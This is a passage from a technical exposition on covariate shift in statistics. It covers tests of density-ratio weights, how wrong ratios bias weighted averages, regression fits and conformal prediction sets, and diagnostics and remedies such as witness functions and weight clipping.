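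On the diamonds data, which has six inputs, most of the ratio-based tests had type I error rates close to 5%, whether they estimated the ratio with LLR or KLR. On the superconductor data, which has 81 inputs, several tests rejected true hypotheses too often with LLR, especially the classifier test. KLR controlled these errors considerably better but took longer to compute. At $n = 2{,}000$, the quadratic MMD test took 0.6 seconds with LLR and 40 seconds with KLR.

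Bordino and Berrett ran the DRPT on the diamonds data, using 80% of the sample to fit the ratio. At $n = 2{,}000$ they report these rejection rates:

| Test | True hypothesis, LLR | True hypothesis, KLR | False hypothesis, LLR | False hypothesis, KLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRPT | 3.5% | 3.0% | 71.5% | 66.5% |
| Conformal (CP) | 9.25% | 5.0% | 93.0% | 97.25% |
| Debiased conformal (DCP) | 4.0% | 2.0% | 79.5% | 97.0% |

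The DRPT controlled its error with both ratios, but it had less power than the conformal tests. The conformal test with LLR rejected too many true hypotheses, so its 93% is not a fair comparison. With KLR, both conformal tests controlled their error and detected the change far more often than the DRPT. The simulated change favors the conformal tests because it is log-linear in $y$, which their classifiers can easily learn, whereas the DRPT used a general-purpose kernel.

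In practice, a wrong ratio can cause false rejections that these experiments, despite their low error rates, would not reveal. When Lee and colleagues made the hypothesis true, they also made the outcome independent of the inputs, which removed the real relationship between a diamond's size and its price. No set of input weights can then distort the distribution of the outcome. In the running example, if the outcome were a coin flip, weights of $2x$ and $x^2$ would both give the correct rate of 1s, 50%. If the outcome is 1 with probability $x$, weights of $x^2$ give 75% instead of the true 66.7%.

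In one simulation by Lee and colleagues, the outcome depended on three of ten inputs, and the log-ratio was linear in the logarithm of each input, as in the running example. They fitted LLR in the inputs themselves, so the estimated ratio was wrong. The quadratic MMD test rejected a true hypothesis 60% of the time at $n = 200$ and 83% of the time at $n = 2{,}000$. The rate rose because more data made the test better at detecting the error in the ratio. When they restricted every input to the range from 0.1 to 0.9, where a log-linear ratio fits better, the rate fell to about 5 to 7%.

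### How much data to spend on the ratio

Even with the right kind of model, the test can fail if too little of the data goes to fitting the ratio. Lee and colleagues varied this share in a scenario with ten inputs, for which LLR was correctly specified. The outcome was a cosine of the sum of the inputs plus noise. To make the hypothesis false, they replaced the cosine in one group with another function. The quadratic MMD test gave these rejection rates:

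| Share of data used to fit the ratio | True, $n = 200$ | True, $n = 2{,}000$ | False, $n = 200$ | False, $n = 2{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 95% | 91% | 99% | 100% |
| 50% | 42% | 25% | 81% | 97% |
| 80% | 9% | 7% | 66% | 87% |

With 20% of the data for fitting, the test rejected in almost every case, so its apparent power is meaningless. At $n = 200$, that left 40 observations to estimate 11 coefficients. Ten times as much data barely helped. The estimated density ratio became more accurate, but the test became more sensitive at about the same rate, because there were still four test observations for every fitting observation.

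The conformal test rejected a true hypothesis 4 to 5% of the time at $n = 200$ with all three splits, but its power was only about 29%. Lee and colleagues recommend an 80/20 split for the MMD tests, which is a sensible starting point, but the right split also depends on the number of inputs and the ratio model.

### What a rejection means

A rejection on pairs can look the same whether it comes from a change in how the outcome depends on the inputs or from a wrong input ratio. Suppose one analyst states $x^2$ in the running example, where the outcome is still 1 with probability $x$. The weighted training data give a predicted rate of 1s of 75%, but the deployment rate is 66.7%. Another analyst states the correct ratio, but in deployment the outcome is now 1 with probability $0.875x$. The predicted rate is then 66.7% and the deployment rate is 58.3%. In both cases, the deployment rate is 8.3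 percentage points below the prediction.

Chen and Lei found the same ambiguity in real data. They divided 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections into two groups at the median air speed, then moved a random 5% of the measurements to the other group. Since the division depends only on an input and chance, the distribution of the outcome given the inputs is the same in both groups. The debiased test still rejected this hypothesis with linear models, giving a p-value of 0, but gave a p-value of 1 with a combination of flexible models.

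The results differ because the true ratio is about 19 on one side of the median speed and about 1/19 on the other, and LLR in the inputs can't represent such a sudden jump. Debiasing did not fully protect the test, which still rejected when the flexible models estimated $\alpha$ but LLR supplied the ratio. The flexible version was not simply too weak to reject, because it did reject when Chen and Lei split the data by the noise level itself, which does change the outcome given the inputs.

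### A testing order

To separate the two explanations, test the ratio on the inputs before using it on pairs:

1. Fit the ratio on one set of inputs from both populations and freeze it.
2. Test the frozen ratio on new inputs, without outcomes. If the test rejects, improve the ratio and test it again on fresh inputs before moving on.
3. If the ratio passes, test it on pairs that played no part in the fitting.
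4. If the test on pairs rejects, repeat it with a ratio from a different kind of model, and run a conditional independence test as well.

Step 2 should use a larger sample than step 3, because an input test on a small sample can easily pass a ratio that is wrong enough to cause a rejection on pairs. A larger sample is usually available, since unlabelled inputs tend to be much more plentiful than labelled pairs. The input test should also be sensitive to the inputs that matter most for the outcome. For instance, a small error in the weights for diamond size could produce a large error in the predicted prices.

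If the ratio passes a demanding test on inputs and the test on pairs rejects, the more likely explanation is a change in how the outcome depends on the inputs, especially if the rejection survives step 4. If replacing LLR with KLR makes the rejection disappear, as flexible models did with the aircraft noise data, a wrong ratio is the more likely explanation, though the new test may instead have less power. The conditional independence test provides a partly separate check because it does not weight the pairs by the ratio. However, on the superconductor data, one such test, the generalised covariance measure, rejected true hypotheses more often as the sample grew.

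If the ratio is right and the outcome still depends on the inputs in the same way, testing both hypotheses at the 5% level gives up to a 10% chance of at least one false rejection. Testing each at 2.5% limits that chance to at most 5%. The repeated tests in steps 2 and 4 are for diagnosis, and picking the most convenient p-value from them would invalidate the 5% limit.

If neither test rejects, the data are compatible with a correct ratio and an outcome that still depends on the inputs in the same way, but a test on a small labelled sample may miss a substantial change. The analyst can estimate the test's power by simulating pairs of samples of the planned sizes, with a change large enough to matter, and running the test on each pair.

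When a test on pairs correctly rejects, the cause may also be an input that nobody recorded. Suppose a clinic's outcomes depend on a patient's score and age, but the data contain only the score. If the deployment patients are older at every score, the distribution of outcomes given the score changes, even though the distribution given both score and age stays the same. Recording age and including it in the ratio could restore the covariate shift assumption.

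## What wrong weights do to averages, trained models and prediction sets

A density ratio that fails its test may still be good enough to use. The harm depends on how the analyst uses the weights, and the same wrong ratio can improve one estimate while worsening another.

### Averages

Let $w$ be the weights in use, rescaled so that $E_f[w(X)] = 1$, and let $r$ be the true ratio. In large samples the weighted average of a quantity $h$ approaches $E_f[w(X)h(X)]$. By the weighting identity, the deployment average is $E_f[r(X)h(X)]$, so the bias is

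$$E_f\big[(w(X)-r(X))\,h(X)\big].$$

Since $w$ and $r$ both average 1, their difference averages 0, so the bias is the covariance, over training inputs, between the error in the weights and $h$. Even a large error in the weights causes no bias if it is uncorrelated with $h$.

This gives two bounds. Subtracting the midpoint of the range of $h$ gives

$$|\text{bias}| \le (h_{\max}-h_{\min})\cdot\tfrac12 E_f|w(X)-r(X)|,$$

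where the last factor is the total variation distance between $g$ and the population that the weights imply. Subtracting the mean of $h$ and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$|\text{bias}| \le \mathrm{sd}_f(h)\cdot\sqrt{E_f\big[(w(X)-r(X))^2\big]}.$$

In the running example, LLR in $x$ has the limiting ratio $0.2555\,e^{2.328x}$. Dividing by its average of 1.016 gives $w(x) = 0.2515\,e^{2.328x}$. The total variation distance is 0.077, as found earlier, so any deployment probability computed with these weights is off by at most 7.7 percentage points.

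| Deployment quantity | True value | Unweighted | LLR's limiting weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of $x$ | 0.667 | 0.500 | 0.678 |
| Share below 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.100 | 0.028 |
| Share from 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.163 |
| Share from 0.20 to 0.79 | 0.584 | 0.590 | 0.507 |
| Share above 0.9 | 0.190 | 0.100 | 0.230 |

The wrong weights remove 93% of the error in the mean and more than half of the error in the share above 0.9. But the share from 0.4 to 0.6 was exactly right without weights, and weighting makes it almost a fifth too low. The error is largest, and reaches the bound, for the share from 0.20 to 0.79, because LLR's weights are too small throughout that range and too large on both sides of it.

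Mistakes like these can reverse a comparison between two models. Suppose model A is wrong on inputs from 0.4 to 0.6 and model B is wrong on inputs above 0.9. In deployment, B is slightly better, with an error rate of 19% against A's 20%. LLR's weights make A look better, with estimates of 16.3% for A and 23% for B. The unweighted error rates, 20% for A and 10% for B, exaggerate the gap but rank the models correctly.

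More data makes the problem harder to notice. With 10,000 training inputs, the weighted estimate of the share above 0.9 has a standard error of about 0.006, so a 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.218 to 0.242. The true value, 0.190, is well below that range. The analyst divides by the total weight. Dividing by the number of points instead would give a mean input of 0.689 and nearly double the bias.

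When $h$ is an outcome, sampling noise enters as well. Write $m(x)$ for the average outcome at input $x$. Yu and Szepesvári (2012), in *Analysis of Kernel Mean Matching under Covariate Shift*, split the error of a weighted average outcome into parts, which we can group as

$$\frac1n\sum_i w_i\big(y_i-m(x_i)\big)+\frac1n\sum_i\big(w_i-r(x_i)\big)m(x_i)+\Big[\frac1n\sum_i r(x_i)m(x_i)-E_g[Y]\Big].$$

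The first part is noise in the outcomes, and the third is random sampling variation in the training inputs. Both shrink as the sample grows. The second part is the bias formula with $m$ in place of $h$, and it remains even in large samples if the errors in the weights correlate with the outcome.

The error in the weighted average can also be zero when the weights are wrong. The wrong ratio $\tfrac13+2x^2$ from earlier gives the correct mean input for deployment, so it gives exactly the right rate of 1s if the outcome is 1 with probability $x$. If that probability is $x^2$ instead, it gives a rate of 51.1% when the correct rate is 50%.

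Yu and Szepesvári use the same principle to explain why kernel mean matching can work without recovering the true ratio. The method makes weighted averages of the kernel's features equal to their deployment averages. If the kernel can represent $m$, matching those features is enough to get the average outcome right, and the error shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$ in both sample sizes. If the kernel can only approximate $m$, their guarantee is weaker. In one intermediate case the error bound shrinks like $n^{-1/4}$, so halving it takes 16 times as much data instead of four. If the kernel suits $m$ badly, the rate may be only logarithmic.

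### Effective sample size

Analysts often report the *effective sample size* of a weighted sample,

$$\mathrm{ESS} = \frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

The formula comes from the variance of a weighted average. If each value has variance $\sigma^2$ whatever its weight, the average has variance $\sigma^2\sum_i w_i^2/(\sum_i w_i)^2$, which equals $\sigma^2/\mathrm{ESS}$. The ESS is $n$ when all weights are equal and close to 1 when one point has nearly all the weight.

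In large samples, the ESS as a share of $n$ is $1/E_f[w(X)^2]$ for weights that average 1. The formula uses only the weights, so it measures how unequal they are, not whether they are right. The true weights $2x$ give 75%, and LLR's limiting weights give 71%, which would not look suspicious. Constant weights give 100% in every problem, and weights proportional to $\sqrt x$, which correct for only part of the shift, give 89%.

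The ESS is only approximate, even as a measure of precision. With the correct weights $2x$, the training sample estimates the mean input about as precisely as a deployment sample 94% of its size. For the share of inputs above 0.9, this falls to 57%, because those inputs get the largest weights.

A low ESS is still worth knowing about. If the mean of a normal input with variance 1 shifts by $\delta$, the correct weights give an ESS of $e^{-\delta^2}$ times the sample size, or 37% of it for a shift of 1 and under 2% for a shift of 2. Small shifts in many covariates also add up. If 81 independent covariates of this kind each shift by a quarter of a standard deviation, the ESS is about 0.6% of the sample size.

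### A wrong ratio and a wrong prediction model

When a model is trained on weighted data, whether a wrong density ratio matters depends largely on whether the model can represent the true relationship between inputs and outcomes. A straight line, for example, cannot represent a curved relationship.

Shimodaira's 2000 paper, which defined covariate shift, also made this point. Tian (2024), in *Lecture 3*, gives a short proof for models fitted by maximum likelihood. Suppose some parameter value $\theta^*$ gives the true distribution of the outcome at every input. At each $x$, the expected loss of any other value $\theta$ exceeds that of $\theta^*$ by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two predicted distributions, which is never negative. The inequality still holds after averaging over inputs from any population. So $\theta^*$ minimises the expected loss in training, in deployment and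 under any other positive weights, including wrong ones.

If the prediction model is correct, the fit will approach the right answer even when the ratio is badly wrong. Weighting then only adds variance. Suppose that in the running example the outcome is $x$ plus noise of constant variance $\sigma^2$, and we fit a straight line by least squares to $n$ training points. In deployment, the fitted line's average squared distance from the true line is about $2\sigma^2/n$ without weights and $2.4\sigma^2/n$, or 20% more, with the correct weights.

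Now suppose the average outcome at $x$ is $x^2$, so no straight line matches it. Different weights then produce different fitted lines. The last column gives each line's average squared distance from the true curve in deployment, in thousandths, for a sample large enough that noise is negligible.

| Training weights | Fitted line | Squared error in deployment |
|---|---|---|
| None | $x - 0.167$ | 5.6 |
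| Correct, $2x$ | $1.2x - 0.3$ | 3.3 |
| LLR's limiting weights | $1.157x - 0.260$ | 3.6 |
| Too steep, $3x^2$ | $1.333x - 0.4$ | 4.4 |
| Wrong direction, $2(1-x)$ | $0.8x - 0.1$ | 16.7 |

Each row gives the best line for the population that its weights imply. For LLR, that population is close enough to deployment that the line gets 89% of the possible improvement. The weights $3x^2$ overcorrect but still give a lower error than no weighting. Weights that favour small inputs, when deployment has more large ones, give three times the error of no weighting.

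The correct weights also increase variance, so they help only when there is enough data. Here they reduce the squared error from misfit by about 0.0022 and add about $0.4\sigma^2/n$ from noise, so they lower the total error once $n$ exceeds roughly $180\sigma^2$. That is 180 points if the noise has a standard deviation of 1, and 45 points if it is 0.5.

How much weighting helps also depends on how badly the model fits. *Robust Learning under Uncertain Test Distributions* (Wen, Yu and Greiner, 2014) illustrates this with straight lines fitted to inputs from −1.5 to 2.5. If the true function is a strongly bent cubic and deployment covers only the range from −0.5 to 0.5, a line fitted for that range can be much better than one fitted to all the data. Weighting helps little under any shift if the best line is close to the true function everywhere. It also helps little if the line is wrong at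 a single point, unless deployment inputs concentrate there.

Wen and colleagues test which case applies with a game in which the analyst picks a model and an adversary picks weights from a set of plausible shifts to maximize the model's loss. They find the model with the smallest worst-case loss and compare it with the ordinary unweighted fit. If the unweighted fit has a larger worst-case loss, no single model is best under every shift in the set, and weighting can help if one of the harmful shifts occurs. If the two worst-case losses are equal, the unweighted fit is usually adequate, although Wen and colleagues acknowledge contrived exceptions.

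A simpler check compares the weighted and unweighted fits. Kato and Kawarazaki (2019), in *Model Specification Test with Unlabeled Data*, use this comparison to test the prediction model. A correct linear model has the same limiting coefficients with and without weights, so a difference too large to be chance is evidence that the model is wrong. In the example above, the slope moves from 1 to 1.2. Equal coefficients don't prove the model is correct, since a wrong model can have the same best fit in both populations.

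The reasoning behind this test still holds when the ratio is wrong, because a correct model has the same limit under any positive weights. The standard errors need more care, because Kato and Kawarazaki's variance formula for the weighted fit assumes that the noise is smaller where the weights are larger. With constant noise, the formula gives $2\sigma^2/n$ for the prediction error in the running example, instead of the correct $2.4\sigma^2/n$.

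### Weighted least squares in practice

Weighting by the correct ratio can also do worse than not weighting when the prediction model is wrong and the sample is small. Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026), in *Handling covariate shift by model averaging*, simulated this with six normal covariates. The training covariates had mean 0 and standard deviation 1.5. In deployment the standard deviation was 1, and the means of the first two covariates moved to 1.2 or, for a stronger shift, 1.5. The true relationship included two cubic terms and an interaction, but the fitted model was linear. They estimated the ratio by KLIEP and used between 50 and 200 labelled training points.

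Ordinary least squares did particularly well when the sample was small and the outcomes were noisy. As the noise fell, methods with stronger weighting improved relative to it, because the misfit of the linear model then made up more of the error. Using the true ratio led to broadly the same conclusions, so errors in the estimated ratio were not the main reason that weighting did poorly with small samples.

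The low effective sample size is a likely explanation. With the correct weights in this design, it is about 15% of the actual sample size under the milder shift and 9% under the stronger one. For 50 training points, that is equivalent to about seven and five points respectively, to fit a model with seven coefficients.

Zhang and colleagues also predicted birth weights in the United States in 2024 from a linear model trained on 2016 births. Fully weighted least squares had the largest average error of the ten methods at every sample size. With 50 training records, its squared error averaged 0.0142 kg² more than that of the best method in each repetition, compared with 0.0112 for ordinary least squares and 0.0103 for their own method, which averages fits with different strengths of weighting. With 200 records, weighted and ordinary least squares differed by only about 0.0001 kg². The true ratio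 is unknown, so this comparison can't separate the effect of a wrong ratio from the variance that weighting adds.

Liu and colleagues analyse weighted kernel regression with an estimated, possibly unbounded ratio. Their near-optimal rates require the number of unlabelled samples used to estimate the ratio to grow as a power of the number of labelled samples, and a higher power extends the guarantee to a wider range of problems. An analyst who collects many more labelled records but keeps the old ratio should therefore expect the ratio's errors to account for a growing share of the total error.

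### Neural networks

A large neural network may be able to fit every training outcome exactly. With squared loss, each term of the weighted sum is then zero whatever its weight, so the weights do not affect the minimum. They may still affect which of the many perfect fits the optimiser reaches.

Classification leads to a similar result by a different route. Let the margin $t$ be the network's log-odds in favour of the correct class. When $t$ is large, the weighted logistic loss is approximately

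$$w\log(1+e^{-t}) \approx w\,e^{-t} = e^{-(t-\log w)},$$

so a weight amounts to a fixed change in the margin. In the running example, inputs at 0.9 and 0.1 have weights of 1.8 and 0.2, a difference of $\log 9$, or about 2.2, on the margin scale. This is substantial when typical margins are around 3 and hardly noticeable when they are around 30. If training continues on data that the network can separate perfectly, the margins keep growing and the influence of the weights fades. Early stopping or a strong penalty on the network's parameters keeps the margins small and preserves more of that influence.

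A wrong ratio then also has less effect on training such a network. It still has its full effect on any weighted estimate of the network's deployment error, because that estimate is an ordinary weighted average over held-out data.

High-dimensional inputs cause another difficulty because the density ratio must account for every change in the inputs, including changes unrelated to the outcome. Suppose the running example gains a second input $z$, independent of $x$ and normal with variance 1, whose mean moves from 0 in training to 1 in deployment. The correct ratio becomes $2x\,e^{z-1/2}$, and the effective sample size falls from 75% to 28% of $n$. If the outcome depends only on $x$ and the model uses only $x$, the weights $2x$ still give the right expected loss and keep the effective sample size at 75% of $n$. But $2x$ is not the density ratio of the full inputs, so a DRPT on both $x$ and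 $z$ would reject it given enough data.

Jiao, Kang and colleagues (2026) build a method for neural networks on this idea in *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift*. They train a network on the labelled data to summarise the inputs in a few numbers, estimate the density ratio of those numbers with a domain classifier, and then fit a predictor to the numbers, using the ratio as weights. If the summary keeps everything in the inputs relevant to the outcome, weighting by its ratio preserves the expected deployment loss and averages out the irrelevant variation in the weights.

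Their error bounds depend on the number of summary features instead of the number of inputs, which could greatly reduce the data needed. For functions with two derivatives, halving the bound takes about 4,096 times as much data with 20 inputs, but eight times as much with a two-number summary, up to logarithmic factors. In experiments on six synthetic and real datasets, their method had the highest average accuracy of four controlled variants.

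The condition on the summary can fail, because a summary that drops a relevant input may create a change in the outcome that wasn't there before, as the patients' unrecorded age did in the clinic example. No ratio on the summary could correct for that change. Jiao and colleagues include this loss in their general bound. If labelled deployment data are available, an analyst can look for the change by running a conditional two-sample test on the summary and the outcome.

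### Prediction sets

Instead of a single prediction, a model can give a set of outcomes that should contain the true one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. *Weighted conformal prediction*, which Tibshirani and colleagues introduced in 2019, builds such sets under covariate shift:

1. Fit a model on one part of the labelled training data.
2. On the other part, the calibration data, compute a score for each point that measures how wrong the model is, such as the absolute error.
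3. For a new input $x$, give each calibration score the weight $r(x_i)$ and add an infinite score with weight $r(x)$. The threshold is the smallest score at which the scores up to that point carry a share $1-\alpha$ of the total weight.
4. Include every outcome whose score would not exceed the threshold.

In the small example used to explain WATCH, $r(x) = x$, the calibration inputs 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 have errors of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6, and the new input is 0.8. The errors of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 get 21%, 8% and 38% of the total weight, and the infinite score gets 33%. For 50% coverage the threshold is 0.6, so the set extends 0.6 on either side of the prediction. Without weights, each score would get 25% and the threshold would be 0.3.

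If the ratio is right, the set contains the true outcome with probability at least $1-\alpha$ at any sample size. With an estimated ratio, this guarantee no longer holds exactly. Lei and Candès proved that the loss of coverage is at most

$$\tfrac12 E_f|w(X)-r(X)|,$$

the total variation distance again. For LLR's limiting weights, this allows the coverage of a nominal 90% set to drop to about 82%.

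The actual coverage depends on where the model makes its errors. Suppose that at each input $x$ the model's absolute error is uniform between 0 and $x$, so that large inputs are harder to predict. With a large calibration sample, the nominal 90% sets perform as follows:

| Calibration weights | Threshold | Coverage in deployment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.588 | 83.0% |
| Correct, $2x$ | 0.684 | 90.0% |
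| LLR's limiting weights | 0.704 | 91.3% |
| Too steep, $3x^2$ | 0.729 | 92.7% |

Both wrong ratios put too much weight on the largest inputs, where the errors are largest, so the sets are too wide and cover more than they should. An analyst who checked only whether the sets missed too many outcomes would not notice the problem.

Coverage falls if the model instead fails where LLR's weights are too small. The true miss rate is at most $\max r(x)/w(x)$ times the weighted one. That maximum is 1.26 here, at an input of 0.43. If all the misses came from inputs between 0.36 and 0.505, the weighted miss rate would be 10% and the true one 12.5%. The worst possible coverage for this ratio is therefore about 87.5%, well above the 82% that the general bound allows.

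*Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (Pournaderi, 2026) proves in general that only the part of the weight error correlated with the score can change coverage, so errors that average out among points with the same score don't change it. The bias formula for averages gives the same result because the miss rate is the average of a quantity that is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise.

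A simulation shows how large the difference can be. Pournaderi drew five inputs uniformly between −1 and 1 and shifted only the first, by a ratio proportional to $e^{2x_1}$ with a maximum of 4.07. The spread of the outcome also depended on the first input. Pournaderi estimated the ratio with a correctly specified LLR and with kernel density estimates, a different method from KLR. The fourth column below gives the largest change in coverage that the wrong ratio could cause at any threshold.

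| Estimator | Inputs per sample | Average absolute error of the ratio | Largest change in coverage | Largest weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLR | 250 | 0.12 | 0.003 | 6.2 |
| LLR | 1,000 | 0.12 | 0.002 | 6.5 |
| LLR | 4,000 | 0.04 | 0.005 | 4.5 |
| Kernel density | 1,000 | 0.69 | 0.003 | 36.5 |

The kernel ratio was very inaccurate, with a total variation distance of 0.19 after rescaling, but it changed coverage by no more than 0.3 percentage points. Most of its error lay in directions unrelated to the model's score. The LLR ratios were several times more accurate and had about the same effect on coverage. The small differences in the coverage column are within the simulation's precision.

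This outcome depends on how the ratio's errors relate to the score, which nobody knows in advance. A prediction model with large errors in other regions would have a different score, and the same kernel ratio could then harm its results much more.

### A stronger guarantee and the largest weight

The usual guarantee is for coverage averaged over all the calibration samples the analyst might have drawn, so coverage may be lower for the one sample the analyst has. In a similar simulation with 95% sets and the correct weights, about half of the calibration samples gave coverage below 95%. A stronger guarantee, called *probably approximately correct* (PAC) or training-conditional, requires coverage to reach its target for most calibration samples, say 95% of them.

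To achieve this, Pournaderi raises the level of the weighted quantile from $1-\alpha$ to $1-\alpha+\gamma$. If the ratio is correct and never exceeds $B$, and there are $m$ calibration points, the probability that the threshold is still too low is at most

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{m\gamma^2}{2B\alpha(1-\alpha)+\tfrac83B\gamma}\right).$$

In the running example, $B = 2$. With 1,000 calibration points and 90% sets, $\gamma = 0.042$ is enough for the guarantee to hold in 95% of calibration samples, so the analyst would calibrate the sets at 94.2%. LLR's limiting weights have a maximum of 2.58 and need $\gamma = 0.049$. The guarantee would apply to the population that those weights imply, and coverage in the real population could still differ by the amounts above.

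The kernel ratio's maximum was 36.5, nine times the true value. With 2,000 calibration points, this ratio needed $\gamma = 0.196$, but a 90% set allows only 0.1 before the level exceeds 100%, so the method returned the set of all possible outcomes. The LLR ratios needed $\gamma$ between 0.045 and 0.057 and gave usable sets. A few huge weights can make the stronger guarantee useless even if the ratio hardly affects average coverage.

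Pournaderi's sharper bounds depend less on the maximum weight. If a subgroup makes up 0.05% of the training data and about 1% of deployment, its weight is 21 and everyone else's is close to 1. The main term of the sharper bound uses the average weight over the 5% of deployment with the largest weights, which is 5.2. The maximum still enters the smaller terms, and an analyst with an estimated ratio has to show that the estimate has no larger values elsewhere. Clipping the largest weights reduces the maximum but introduces some bias.

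None of these calculations can show that the ratio is wrong; that requires data from deployment. Pournaderi points out that the labelled calibration data are the same whether deployment follows the true ratio or the estimated one, so nobody can use them to tell which population the sets will cover.

*KMM-CP* (Laghuvarapu, Deb and Sun, 2026) bounds the coverage error using two main terms and a further term that allows for scores the kernel cannot represent. The first main term is proportional to the MMD between the weighted calibration inputs and the deployment inputs, so it measures whether the weights are right. The second is proportional to $1/\sqrt{\mathrm{ESS}}$ and measures how unevenly the weights are spread. The method chooses the weights by kernel mean matching with a cap on each weight, which limits both main terms. In tests on predicting molecular properties, it cut the coverage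 error by more than half compared with existing methods.

The bound is too loose to certify a particular prediction set. With an effective sample size of 750, its second term alone is 0.23 at 95% confidence, more than twice the 10% miss rate of a typical set. Reducing that term to 0.05 would require an effective sample size of about 15,500.

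## Acting on the result of the test

A DRPT p-value alone cannot show whether the weights are good enough to use, because that depends on which errors the test could have found and how much those errors would change the final estimate.

### If the test does not reject

A non-rejection does not prove that the ratio is right, because the test may have been too weak to find the error. Simulation shows which errors it would have caught:

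1. Choose a wrong version of the story: a ratio $r'$ that could plausibly be the truth instead of the stated $r$.
2. Split the training inputs in two. Resample one half evenly to make a training group, and the other half with probabilities proportional to $r'$ to make a deployment group, both of the real sizes.
3. Run the DRPT on these groups with the stated $r$.
4. Repeat a few hundred times and record how often it rejects.

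Suppose an analyst states $r(x) = x$ in the running example, with 250 inputs per group, and worries that the true ratio is some other power of $x$. The table gives approximate rejection rates for a test based on the mean of $\log x$, and the share of 1s in deployment if the outcome is 1 with probability $x$. Under the stated ratio, that share is 66.7%.

| True exponent | Chance of rejecting $r(x) = x$ | True rate of 1s | Error of the 66.7% estimate, in points |
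|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | over 95% | 60.0% | +6.7 |
| 0.8 | 30% | 64.3% | +2.4 |
| 1.2 | 20% | 68.8% | −2.1 |
| 1.5 | 70% | 71.4% | −4.8 |
| 2 | over 95% | 75.0% | −8.3 |

An analyst learns something from a non-rejection if an error of seven points is acceptable, but almost nothing if the rate must be accurate to within two points.

A tolerance on the final estimate is therefore more useful than a p-value. The analyst computes the rate for each exponent in the confidence set and checks whether all the rates are acceptable. If the estimated exponent is 1, the confidence set is roughly 0.7 to 1.3, which gives rates from 63% to 70%. This assumes the true ratio is a power of $x$.

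When the estimate feeds a yes-or-no decision, the analyst can ask how wrong the ratio would have to be to reverse the decision. *Bayesian Sensitivity of Causal Inference Estimators under Evidence-Based Priors* (2026) describes one such measure, Gupta and Rothenhäusler's s-value, which is the smallest covariate shift that would change the sign of an estimated effect. If the clinic hires staff only when the rate is above 60%, the exponent would have to be 0.5 or lower to change the decision, and the test would almost certainly have detected an exponent that low.

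### If a very large sample rejects

With enough data, the test rejects even ratios whose errors hardly matter, so we look instead at the bias those errors cause in a weighted average. We can't compute this bias directly from its formula, which contains the unknown true ratio. But we can estimate it by fitting a model $\hat m(x)$ of the average outcome given $x$ to the labelled training data, then using its prediction as the feature in the earlier check of means. The difference between the prediction's weighted training mean and its deployment mean estimates the bias without requiring deployment outcomes.

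For LLR's limiting weights and an outcome that is 1 with probability $x$, the bias is 67.9% minus 66.7%, or 1.2 points. Many users would accept that, but it can make the confidence interval unreliable. Kang and Schafer (2008), in *Demystifying Double Robustness*, give a rule of thumb that intervals and tests begin to deteriorate when the bias exceeds about 40% of the estimate's standard deviation. With 250 training records, the bias is 38% of the standard deviation, and a nominal 95% interval covers the truth about 93% of the time. With 10,000 records, the same bias is 2.4 standard deviations, and coverage falls to about a third. An analyst who keeps these weights should report the 1.2-point bias separately and not rely on the interval.

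### Finding where the ratio is wrong

If the bias is too large, the next step is to find the inputs that cause it. The simplest way is to divide the inputs into regions and compare each region's weighted training count with its deployment count. This table shows that comparison for LLR's limiting weights, with 1,000 inputs per group and every count at its average value.

| Inputs | Weighted training count | Deployment count | Gap in standard errors |
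|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 64 | 40 | +3.0 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 102 | 120 | −1.4 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 163 | 200 | −2.2 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 259 | 280 | −1.0 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 412 | 360 | +2.1 |

The weights are too large at both ends and too small in between. Dividing the deployment count by the weighted count gives a rough correction factor for each region, which is 0.63 at the bottom, 1.23 in the middle and 0.87 at the top.

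With several covariates it is hard to choose regions by hand. The MMD supplies a *witness function*, the function whose averages differ most between the two distributions it compares. For the shifted MMD this is, up to a constant,

$$W(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i\,k(z_i,x),$$

with the same coefficients $c_i$ as in the test statistic. It is positive where the stated weights are too large and negative where they are too small. With a Gaussian kernel of width 0.1 and large samples, it peaks at about 0.017 near $x = 0.05$ and 0.016 near $x = 0.95$, with a trough of −0.022 near the middle.

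The witness function's trough is deeper than its peaks are high, even though $f - h$, the difference between the real training density and the one the ratio predicts, is about twice as large at the ends. The peaks are lower because half of the kernel falls outside the range of the data near 0 and 1. This illustrates the caution in *Two-sample Statistics Based on Anisotropic Kernels* (2017) that a witness function shows where two densities deviate but does not estimate the difference between them. The peaks also do not account for how noisy each region is, and *Interpretable Distribution Features with Maximum Testing Power* (2016) proposes locations that take the variance into account. The estimate works poorly in high dimensions, so it helps to reduce the number of covariates first, as *Model Criticism in Latent Space* (2017) points out.

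A high witness value also doesn't mean that an input is unusual. *Localizing Global Discrepancies* (Dorigo, 2026) separates points that are unusual in themselves from points that contribute to a difference between samples. Here, a patient with a score of 0.95 is ordinary, but the weights for such patients are too large.

### Better features, and smaller weights

The easiest remedy is to refit the ratio with richer features. The corrections in the table rise and then fall, so the log-ratio has to bend downwards. This suggests adding $x^2$ or $\log x$, and $\log x$ makes LLR exact here. KLR did far better than LLR on the superconductor data, and it can fit the bend without an added feature unless its settings keep it close to the old straight line. Adding features and switching to KLR both increase variance.

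*Clipping* replaces every weight above a cap with the cap and then rescales the weights. It reduces the influence of a few training points, but adds some bias if the large weights were right. Capping LLR's limiting weights at 2 happens to remove much of the excess near 1. The estimated mean input falls from 0.679 to 0.670 (the true value is 0.667), and the estimated share above 0.9 falls from 23% to 21% (the true value is 19%). Capping doesn't correct the excess near 0, because the weights there are too large but still below the cap.

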